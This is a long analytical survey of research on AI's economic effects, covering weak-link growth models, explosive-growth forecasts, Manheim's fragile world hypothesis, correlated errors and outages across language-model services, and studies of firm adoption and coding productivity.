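Gans and Goldfarb use these results to criticise indices that rate occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Since a machine can do all three tasks in the example, such an index would rate the job as fully exposed and imply that it is at risk, although the firm does best by keeping the worker for one of them. Imas similarly argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a worker can become more valuable when AI takes over some tasks, but loses the job when it takes over all of them. Imas adds that adopting AI is expensive, so companies have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with only a few tasks. Workers may not benefit even if people remain necessary. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that if technology takes over the most demanding part of a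 job, more people can do what is left, so employment may rise while wages fall.

In other models too, partial automation can add little output. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers learn from each task how to do related ones better. Automating the first few tasks adds hardly any output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers the order of the steps in a job. AI brings gains when it can do several neighbouring steps in one go, so better AI may add little until it can handle a longer chain.

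This is all theory, and how common such jobs are has to be measured. If they are common, small effects so far are poor evidence that effects will stay small. A company could gain almost nothing from AI for years and then gain a lot once the last few steps were automated. This makes the weak-link view harder to distinguish from its rivals in the short run, because people who expect a sudden transformation also expect little to happen just before it.

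### If people stop being the scarce input

The main opposing argument accepts that labour is scarce and holds that AI will make it abundant. A country can build more machines today, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If AI systems could do the workers' jobs, investment could increase the supply of labour as well as the number of machines. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent.

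One estimate, based on the brain's computing power, is that hardware able to match it costs about $15,000. In a simple model where output depends on capital and on workers, including AI workers, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of its output in capital and AI workers. Western countries have saved that much in the past. The estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and the brain's computing power is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

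Research strengthens the effect, because every factory can use the same idea at once. Ideas are getting harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still be explosive unless doubling the number of machines and AI workers raised output by less than about 60 percent.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes when machines can do every task. The disagreement is mainly about when machines will take over the last human tasks, if ever. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that general-purpose robots will do ordinary labour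 as well as a typical person at around the same time. The elasticity between tasks would then no longer matter in the way Jones and Tonetti assume, because most of the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy rather than human labour. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

The evidence for this date is thin. Bayesian Investor cites METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which covers software and other work on computers, and simply claims that the pattern extends to physical work. Recent research on robot dexterity is more relevant, but a robot that manages a few delicate movements in a laboratory is far less capable than one that can rewire an old house. But a forecast of robots in 2030 is easy to check, and if it comes true, Jones and Tonetti's simulation will look far too slow.

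Coey objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, with no way to aim research at the bottlenecks. This objection does not depend on when robots arrive. Improving a bottleneck raises output the most. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the scarce input raised output by 83 percent and doubling the plentiful one raised it by 5 percent, so investors and researchers have strong reason to work on the scarce one. This is a serious criticism, though incentives don't guarantee success. Hospitals and schools have long offered large rewards for greater efficiency, and their costs have kept rising. Coey acknowledges that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a better one.

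Erdil and Besiroglu treat inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land, as a separate problem. Fukuyama thinks that at 10 percent growth a year America, Europe and China would soon run out of farmland, water and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who make this objection seldom say how much growth the limits would allow first. Suppose that in the formula the fixed input has a weight of 5 percent instead of half, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Output then has a ceiling of 1/0.05, or 20 times today's level, which would take more than eleven years to reach at 30 percent growth a year. At an elasticity of 0.3 the ceiling is about 3.6 times today's output, which would take about five years to reach at the same rate. Growth would slow as output neared the ceiling, but a scarce input can leave room for several years of explosive growth. To rule that out, Fukuyama would need to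 show that the limits exist and are close.

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward. Jones argues that large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, which takes time, whereas damage to a single link can cause great harm. An AI system that is superhuman only at writing software could not run a hospital or a kindergarten, but someone could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

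## The view that growing dependence makes the world fragile

The weak links in an economy can break by accident as well as by attack. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis, published in the journal Futures in 2020, concerns such accidents. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a single invention might ruin civilisation. Manheim thinks many useful inventions together could do the same, because people come to depend on all of them at once.

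### The reply to Bostrom

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are mixed or somewhat harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks humanity was lucky that these are hard to make.

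Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as 15 percent of humanity dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

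Manheim answers that an urn without any black balls could still be dangerous, because the white and grey ones accumulate. He therefore replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape in search of rewards. The robot might step into a hidden trap, which corresponds to Bostrom's black ball, or it might dig so carelessly that the ground gives way, which is the danger Manheim adds.

### How dependence adds up

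His main example is farming. An efficient family farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the farm. But the farm depended on few things, and one farm's bad luck rarely struck the others, so a neighbour could lend a horse. A modern farm may need satellites to guide its machines, factories to make the machines' chips, an internet connection, and distant servers whose software helps decide when to water the corn. An earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018), adds the futures markets in which farmers hedge their risks in order to get loans. Because many farms rely on the same satellites and servers, a failure can stop all of them at once, leaving neighbours unable to help each other.

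Manheim uses a simple formula for this. Suppose that a system needs every one of its *N* parts, and that part *i* fails in a given year with probability *Fᵢ*, independently of the rest. The system survives only if all the parts do, so it fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N).

Each part in the table has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a year. In the last two rows, every part has a backup, and the system stops only if a part and its backup both fail.

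| Necessary parts | Backups | Chance that a part and any backup fail | Chance that the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | none | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | independent of the originals | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | share a fault one time in 10,000 | 0.0101% | 9.6% |

Independent backups remove almost all of the danger, but a fault shared by a part and its backup brings most of it back, even though that fault is ten times rarer than the ordinary failure of a part. Adding a second or third backup with the same flaw would barely help.

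Real systems are less fragile than the formula implies, since a driver can steer a tractor by hand when the satellite signal drops. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a lost afternoon and a bankruptcy. Manheim calls it a very basic model and uses it only to show that a system can be far more fragile than its parts.

He thinks shared faults are normal in technology. In an ecosystem, several different species can often do the same job, so a disease that kills one leaves the others. An engineer's backup is usually a copy of the original, so it has the same faults. Software developers deliberately remove duplicate code because one piece is easier to maintain than two, but a bug in that piece then affects everything that uses it. Even competing products can share a weakness. The Spectre security flaw affected processors that guess which instruction will come next and start on it early,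 and closely related flaws turned up in every processor that worked this way.

Shared points of failure are also easy to miss. Car makers had several suppliers of metallic paint, but learned in 2011 that all those suppliers bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami in Japan had shut down. Later research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 percent of their direct suppliers depended on the same supplier one step further back.

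### Why firms underinvest in resilience

Manheim's claim that fragility will keep growing rests on three assumptions, and he accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- In at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, new technologies keep raising efficiency and lowering resilience.
- Growth does not make resources so plentiful that resilience becomes easy to afford.
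- Fragility stays hard to find, so some failures always come as a surprise.

Competition explains why firms would let fragility grow. Resilience is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. A firm that fails can lose only what it has, even if its customers and suppliers lose much more. Suppose a payments company is worth 10 million coins and has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would bankrupt it and cost other people 50 million. A backup system would remove the risk for 500,000 coins a year. The company's own expected loss is 200,000 a year (2 percent of 10 million), so the backup isn't worth buying for the company. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 1.2 million a year (2 percent of 60 million), so society would be better off if the company bought it.

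Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, likewise treats many aspects of safety as public goods that markets undersupply. He mentions the classic remedy of taxing technologies that harm third parties. In the example, a tax equal to the expected harm to others would cost the company 1 million coins a year, so the company would buy the backup to avoid paying it. Such a tax is hard to set before anything has gone wrong. To tax the car makers' reliance on one pigment factory, a government would have had to know about that reliance before the car makers themselves did.

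### From failure to collapse

Manheim names three further conditions that must be met before frequent failures become a collapse. The first is that people cannot return to simpler systems. In his 2018 draft, he imagines a computer network whose transmission system relies on a routing system that can be set up only over the transmission system. The pair works because engineers once assembled it from older versions. If it stopped everywhere, they would need those versions again, and a site that had not kept a copy could not download one. Somebody could mail a copy, unless the post and the telephones had also come to depend on the network.

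Failures must also be rare enough for complexity to build up. An accident draws attention and money to whatever caused it. Without accidents, Manheim argues, a society may go four or five steps past the point where it could have turned back, a problem he calls "complexity overhang". Moderate spending on safety can then make things worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have served as warnings without preventing the large one.

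Finally, failures must spread from one system to another or strike many at once, since unrelated failures would almost never coincide. The 2019 Salesforce outage was a mild case, in which a database mistake gave users access to all of their company's data and the disruption lasted for hours.

The need for failures to be rare is hard to reconcile with the formula. If adding parts makes a system fail more often, people will notice and repair or simplify it, and complexity will stop building up. Collapse therefore requires a risk that grows unnoticed. The pigment factory shows that such risks exist, but the result there was a shortage of car paint, which is much less serious than a collapse.

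### Different dangers, different remedies

Bostrom rejects halting technological development as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. He thinks general protection against a black ball would require strong global governance and policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing a mass killing. To show what that could involve, he describes a device that everybody would wear around the neck and that sends video and sound to computers for analysis. He says he leaves out most of the arguments against such measures because they are already well known.

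Surveillance would do little about fragility, because fragility can grow without anyone intending harm. The farmer who buys better software and the firm that sells it are both acting reasonably. Manheim agrees with Bostrom that limits on technology and effective global governance could help. He advises directing research towards technologies that make systems more resilient, considering what would happen if a new technology failed, and looking for hidden fragility and reducing it where that is cheap. This advice fits well with differential technological development, since a better backup is a protective technology. Worldwide surveillance fits the advice less well, because it would be one more system that everybody relied on, and if it broke down, its protection would vanish everywhere at once.

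### Doubts about collapse

Designed resilience, such as that of computer networks, is the most obvious counterexample, and Manheim grants that some fault-tolerant computing may be more efficient as well as more robust. He answers that engineers plan only for the faults they expect, but planned protection can also cover causes that nobody foresaw. A network that sends data around a broken cable does so whether an anchor or an earthquake cut it. Rerouting cannot help if every machine on the network runs the same faulty program, so the disagreement is again about how many faults the parts have in common.

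Substitution also limits the damage, because people often find that they can manage without something that seemed necessary. The oil company in Arabia turned to camels when it ran short of tyres, and people in the Middle East still moved their goods after carts disappeared there altogether. Depending on others can even make people safer. A village on a trade route can buy grain after a bad harvest that might starve a village that eats only what it grows.

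Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, accept this for small shocks but think connection makes large ones worse. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If somebody ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do. This is a useful correction to Manheim's formula, in which each added dependence only raises the risk. It also means that counting large failures is misleading unless we also count the small ones that connection prevented.

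People learn from failures, too. Manheim worries that they will have too few to learn from, but engineers can rehearse failures by switching parts off on purpose. If a hospital runs without its computers for one day each year, its staff will discover what they have forgotten how to do. Complexity overhang is a good reason to hold such drills, and it makes collapse inevitable only if nobody does.

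The weakest step in the hypothesis is the one from large failures to complete collapse. Manheim's 2018 draft concedes that even if food supplies failed almost completely, some self-sufficient group would probably survive. He replies that a gradual collapse would cause shortages, and that desperate people would take enormous risks to seize what such a group had stored. This is possible, but he gives no historical example. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that recovery might be harder than the original development was, because people have already burned most of the easily reached coal and oil. But survivors could take metal from the ruins of cities. The EA Forum reference page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* gives a weaker version that is easier to defend, in which collapse is not inevitable but deserves perhaps as much concern as extinction because rebuilding would be so difficult.

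Under the formula, collapse "approaches certainty" even if the yearly risk stays fixed and nobody ever invents anything again. A fixed risk of 0.1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of collapse over a thousand years. Manheim's distinctive claim is that the yearly risk rises as technologies accumulate. He supports it by pointing to incentives and examples, but has no figures to show that critical systems now fail more often, or more badly, than they used to.

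### Polycrisis

The related idea of *polycrisis* concerns crises that feed one another. For example, when food prices jump, some governments restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, uses the term *global polycrisis* for crises in several global systems that become so entangled that they do more harm together than they would have done separately. Unlike the fragile world hypothesis, the idea of polycrisis includes no prediction about where technology must lead.

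Arnscheidt and colleagues think the risk of a global catastrophe comes from both hazards, such as a new disease, and the world's vulnerability to them. They think the world is becoming more vulnerable because it is more closely connected, less diverse, and more reliant on technology that no single person fully understands. As an example of a small event with large effects, they cite the container ship Ever Given blocking the Suez Canal in March 2021, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Their remedies include keeping backups of critical infrastructure, dividing it into modules so that a failure stays local, and preserving different ways of responding to the same shock.

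### AI as a shared dependency

Many sectors could come to depend on AI at the same time. AI may also be hard to give up, because a firm that hands its bookkeeping to AI and lets its bookkeepers go cannot easily go back. The firms that have reorganised most thoroughly, and so gained most, would find it hardest to give up. Manheim cites Richard Danzig, a former United States Secretary of the Navy, who argues that competition pushes people out of running automated systems whether or not anyone wants this.

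Suppose 1,000 clinics use AI to schedule patients and write up notes, and each clinic's AI is down on 1 percent of days. If the clinics use separate systems that fail independently, about ten lose their AI on an average day, and almost never more than thirty. Neighbouring clinics can take their urgent patients. If all the clinics use one provider, they all lose their AI at once on three or four days a year. The average number of lost clinic-days is the same in both cases, but the harm is greater with one provider because no neighbouring clinic can take urgent patients during a failure.

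Such outages mostly have ordinary causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents in language model services as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or day-to-day operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's services. A clinic that keeps a competitor's model in reserve may therefore gain less than it expects if both models run in the same data centre. Staff who can still write notes by hand are a more independent backup.

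An AI service can also keep running and make the same mistake for everybody. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrongly. Among 71 models on a test with four possible answers, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Among 349 models on a test that usually had ten possible answers, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

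Buying from a different company helped only a little. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, but more accurate models also did so, even when their makers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The two models may have had a common source that their customers could not see, as the paint suppliers did.

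Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. If 60 percent of mistaken models choose one wrong answer and 20 percent choose each of the other two, then two independent models that are both wrong will agree 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44 percent of the time. That would explain part, but not all, of the gap between 33 and 60 percent. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to a firm that wants a backup, because two models that make the same mistake won't catch each other's errors. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

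### Whether shared models do harm

Most research on the effects of shared models concerns decisions about people, such as hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked them at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, and if all the firms had used one model, it would have been 75 percent. The 20 percent probably includes people who were unsuited to the job, so it is not a pure measure of the harm.

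In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken. A firm that hires the top candidate leaves the runner-up for the next firm, even if both use the same ranking. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. A single algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously, since a mixture of algorithms can pool different strengths and give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. One combined algorithm could provide much of the same benefit, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

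Their argument is persuasive for hiring, where one applicant's loss is another's gain, but it does not extend to outages or to a medical error that every hospital makes at once, because nobody gains from those. Raghavan's earlier work with Jon Kleinberg is closer to Manheim's view of markets. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judgments, because the failures coincide. Still, when a supplier is shared, one repair fixes the problem for everyone. Manheim notes that faults are harder to patch when copies of the software are scattered across a system.

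### Whether AI could make the world more resilient

AI could undermine two of Manheim's assumptions, that fragility stays hard to find and that faults in one system spread to others. His 2018 draft suggests that computer simulation might make fragility easier to find, and an AI system that could read thousands of supply contracts might have identified the dependence on the pigment factory before the tsunami. But firms would have to share those contracts, and competitors are often reluctant to. His later paper mentions mathematical methods for proving that software behaves as intended, which could limit how far one system's faults reach into another.

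The other assumption is that resources stay too scarce for resilience to be cheap. Manheim contrasts two visions of the future. In the engineer Eric Drexler's, technology creates so much wealth that a society can easily afford spare capacity. In Hanson's, people copy human minds into computers, and competition among the copies uses up the surplus. A firm that saves a bookkeeper's salary by using AI faces a small version of this choice. It can spend part of the saving on spare staff for emergencies, or cut its prices to match a rival that has no spare staff. The earlier example of the payments company suggests that, without rules or liability, most firms will cut prices.

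AI lowers the cost of backups most clearly in software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes a majority vote on their outputs. This has always been expensive, but AI makes the extra versions cheap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) found that groups of three and five AI-written versions achieved only 43 and 44 percent, respectively, of the gain in reliability that independent failures would give. When all the versions came from one model, the figure fell below 30 percent. Even where programs failed in different ways, the underlying cause was often the same.

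Suppose a single program is wrong 1 percent of the time. A vote among three independent versions would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote that brings only 43 percent of that improvement would be wrong about 0.58 percent of the time. That is still a large reduction for little money, so correlated failures do not by themselves make the method useless, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) observes. But five versions were hardly better than three, just as extra backups with the same flaw barely help in Manheim's formula. A program by a human team, or a procedure that needs no computer, might add more than a sixth version from another model.

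AI could also speed up recovery. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* recommends more automated repair and automatic switching to working equipment. But a repair system that runs on the same servers as the service it repairs will fail when those servers do, and every AI system needs chips and electricity. Organisations that use AI for recovery therefore need to know what it depends on and keep a way of restarting it by hand.

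## How fast AI is spreading and what slows it

Enough firms now use AI that its modest effects are evidence of what holds it back. If AI lacks complements, gains should appear first in firms that have reorganised their work, and should grow as staff learn, even if the models stay the same. If the models are not yet capable enough, gains should rise with each better model, whether or not a firm has reorganised. If some other input is scarce, AI may greatly speed up one step of the work and still barely raise the final output.

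These predictions overlap. The scarce input may itself be a missing complement, such as experienced staff to check what AI produces. New models keep arriving while people practise using AI, so gains that grow over time could mean either that complements were missing or that earlier models weren't capable enough. A firm that has gained nothing so far fits all three explanations. The most useful studies therefore follow work from one stage to the next, or compare similar firms that differ in one respect.

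### Users and firms

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and about 1.2 billion in September 2026, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. The total counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day. The growth shows that a chatbot can reach people quickly, which neither side disputes.

Firms have moved more slowly. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18 percent said yes in November 2025, and about 22 percent in July 2026. Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the survey asked about using AI "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not know how to answer that, and that the wording left out departments such as finance and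 customer service. When the Bureau began asking about "any business function" instead, the share of firms reporting AI use almost doubled from one survey to the next. Dror Poleg, who charts the series, keeps the two versions separate and warns against reading the jump as growth in AI use.

Eight months of data are a weak basis for predicting AI adoption years ahead. Half of American firms will use AI by the spring of 2031 if adoption keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or by the spring of 2029 if it keeps growing by 22 percent every eight months.

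Firms' forecasts of their AI use have become more accurate. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that forecasts were similarly close in the first half of 2025, when about 9 percent of firms had planned to use AI.

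The yes-or-no question also doesn't capture large differences in AI use. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the Census data, the 18 percent of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. Between 50 and 60 percent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it. Most adopters (57 percent) used it in three or fewer business functions. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

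Small and large firms can buy the same models, so differences in model capability do not easily explain why large firms lead in adoption. Large firms are more likely to have the complements to AI, such as digital records, specialist staff and money for experiments. But part of the gap may come from the kind of work, since many small firms are restaurants or building contractors, where a chatbot has little use. Comparing large and small firms in the same trade would better test whether complements explain the gap.

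Earlier general-purpose technologies took much longer to show results. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to raise American productivity statistics. Productivity growth was slow, below 1.5 percent a year, for the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. The pace of economic expansion doubled in 1915 and stayed high for ten years.

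By the Census measure, AI has spread faster than electricity did. It reached about a fifth of firms less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas electricity supplied under 5 percent of factory power some twenty years after the first generating stations. But the two figures measure different things, because a factory had to install motors to count towards that 5 percent, while a firm counts as using AI if one employee drafts sales letters with it. A closer equivalent to the electricity figure is the share of working hours in which people use AI, which was at most 3.5 percent in August 2024.

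### From use to earnings

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their company was scaling up AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of work themselves, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent credited it with any effect on their company's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as the year before.

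We cannot tell from flat earnings and growing use which explanation is right. The companies may still be paying for reorganisation, the agents may be too unreliable, or employees may spend the hours they save on work that was never holding the company back. About one in five respondents also said running costs had limited their company's use of AI, so computing power is a scarce input for some firms.

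Tinkoff and colleagues single out 92 respondents in the survey who attributed at least 5 percent of their company's earnings to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their company had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. So about 16 percent of the respondents whose companies had redesigned their workflows reported gains this large, compared with about 2 percent of the rest.

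This is what we would expect from a shortage of complements, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only one in six respondents whose companies had redesigned their work reported large gains. A company that is already doing well out of AI has more money and more reason to redesign, so the gains may have come first. Respondents also made their own judgements of the redesign and the gains, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of reorganisation.

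The survey also shows how much managers can overestimate AI's short-term effects. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 percent said it had, and 39 percent now expect a reduction.

National statistics also don't yet show clearly whether AI raises productivity. EIG, the American think tank behind Agglomerations, tested whether sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025 contributed more to productivity growth, and found mixed results. These results are consistent with a J-curve, in which heavy adopters look less productive at first, but also with AI having little effect.

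### Factories that did worse before they did better

The most direct evidence on the J-curve comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey American plants and linked the answers to official records of the plants' output. They also followed a panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The AI was mostly predictive software, such as machine vision that spots faulty products, and predates today's chatbots.

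Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in a plant's AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants. McElheran and colleagues also tried to estimate the causal effect for plants where having enough AI expertise on site tipped the decision to adopt, and found a loss of about 44 percent. They don't consider this typical of all adopters. The second estimate is more than thirty times the first, so the result depends heavily on the method and on which plants it covers.

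The original J-curve was a distortion in the statistics, but McElheran and colleagues found a real loss as well. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs that production had been disrupted.

Early adopters that survived then grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Older plants suffered most of the early losses. About half of their loss was associated with giving up management practices that had worked well before. Practices of this kind include routine performance reviews and production targets known to every worker. They complemented the old way of working, and the plants gave them up before the new way brought gains. Plants that did not use AI seemed to benefit when other plants in the same firm did, so a study of single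 plants can miss part of the gain.

Missing complements explain these results better than missing capability. Weak AI could explain an early loss, but not why the loss was larger at older plants or why half of it was associated with abandoned management practices. The evidence is still incomplete because McElheran and colleagues did not know exactly when each firm adopted AI, their performance data end in 2022, and the later growth figures omit firms that failed during the dip.

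In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), the same researchers report that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI by 2021, and that more productive plants were no more likely to use it. The obstacles managers cited most often were cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by a lack of expertise. "No suitable use" could mean that AI cannot do the job or that nobody at the plant has worked out how it could.

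### Where the gains in coding go

Software is the best place to test whether a scarce input limits output, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who had not, and used the second developer's activity from a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected.

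One study covered three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer; and agents that work unattended. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and the number of releases (published versions of software) by 30 percent.

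To explain the drop, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much as before and human effort stays the same, a stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 / A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The "predicted" columns below show the results of applying the formula stage by stage, starting from the measured increase in lines of code. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and somebody normally reviews the changes before they are merged.

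| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents alongside the programmer, measured | Agents alongside the programmer, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (start) | +741% | (start) |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
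| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

Under this formula, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent if AI helped with nothing else, and autocomplete has already raised them by about that much. Agents did better than the formula predicts at every stage, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to agents doing more of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The scarce input still limited the result, but less so as the tools took over more stages. This supports both the weak-link view and the expectation that better AI will remove weak links one by one.

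The 0.25 figure deserves little weight. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted it to the five later stages only for autocomplete. Most developers had published no releases beforehand, so the release figures come from a small part of the sample. Releases also rose gradually over the study's 30 weeks, and some of the extra code may reach users later.

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. New extensions for the Chrome browser roughly doubled, but their early downloads fell. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no more time to look for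 them. If the limit is users' attention, better coding tools will not raise it. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where attention matters less.

### Practice or better models

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether the gains came from better models or from practice. They took developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and followed them through 2025. Claude Code's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the best available models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in November. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models drove most of the growth.

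That is the clearest support so far for Patel's view that capability is what has been missing. But everyone in the group had started at about the same time, so by November they all had months of practice as well as a better model, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Practice may also matter more with an agent, which a programmer has to learn to direct, than with autocomplete.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, gives contrary evidence from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target in the tenth month.

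The order itself changed little. Each developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. It reached about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and twice its pre-AI level after nine. After removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month, Hao He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The average gain over all the months after adoption was about 42 percent with their basic method. With two stricter methods it was only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. These methods may be too strict, because they attribute much of the rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

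Gains that grow with use fit the idea that people need time to learn, but busy developers also use more AI, so heavy use may partly result from high output. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, so a modern codebase may be a complement that old companies lack. The tools may also be worse at old code, which would be a limit of the AI rather than a missing complement.

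Hao He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models and could not. They tested for a jump after each of three model releases and also in August 2025, a month with no release, when the jump was just as large. Every new model arrived while the whole company was using AI more. Their result does not contradict that of Demirer and colleagues, but it is a reason to distrust simple matches between release dates and rising output. A better test would compare newcomers with experienced users on the day a new model arrives. Equal gains would make the model the likely cause, while much larger gains among experienced users would mean that practice matters too.

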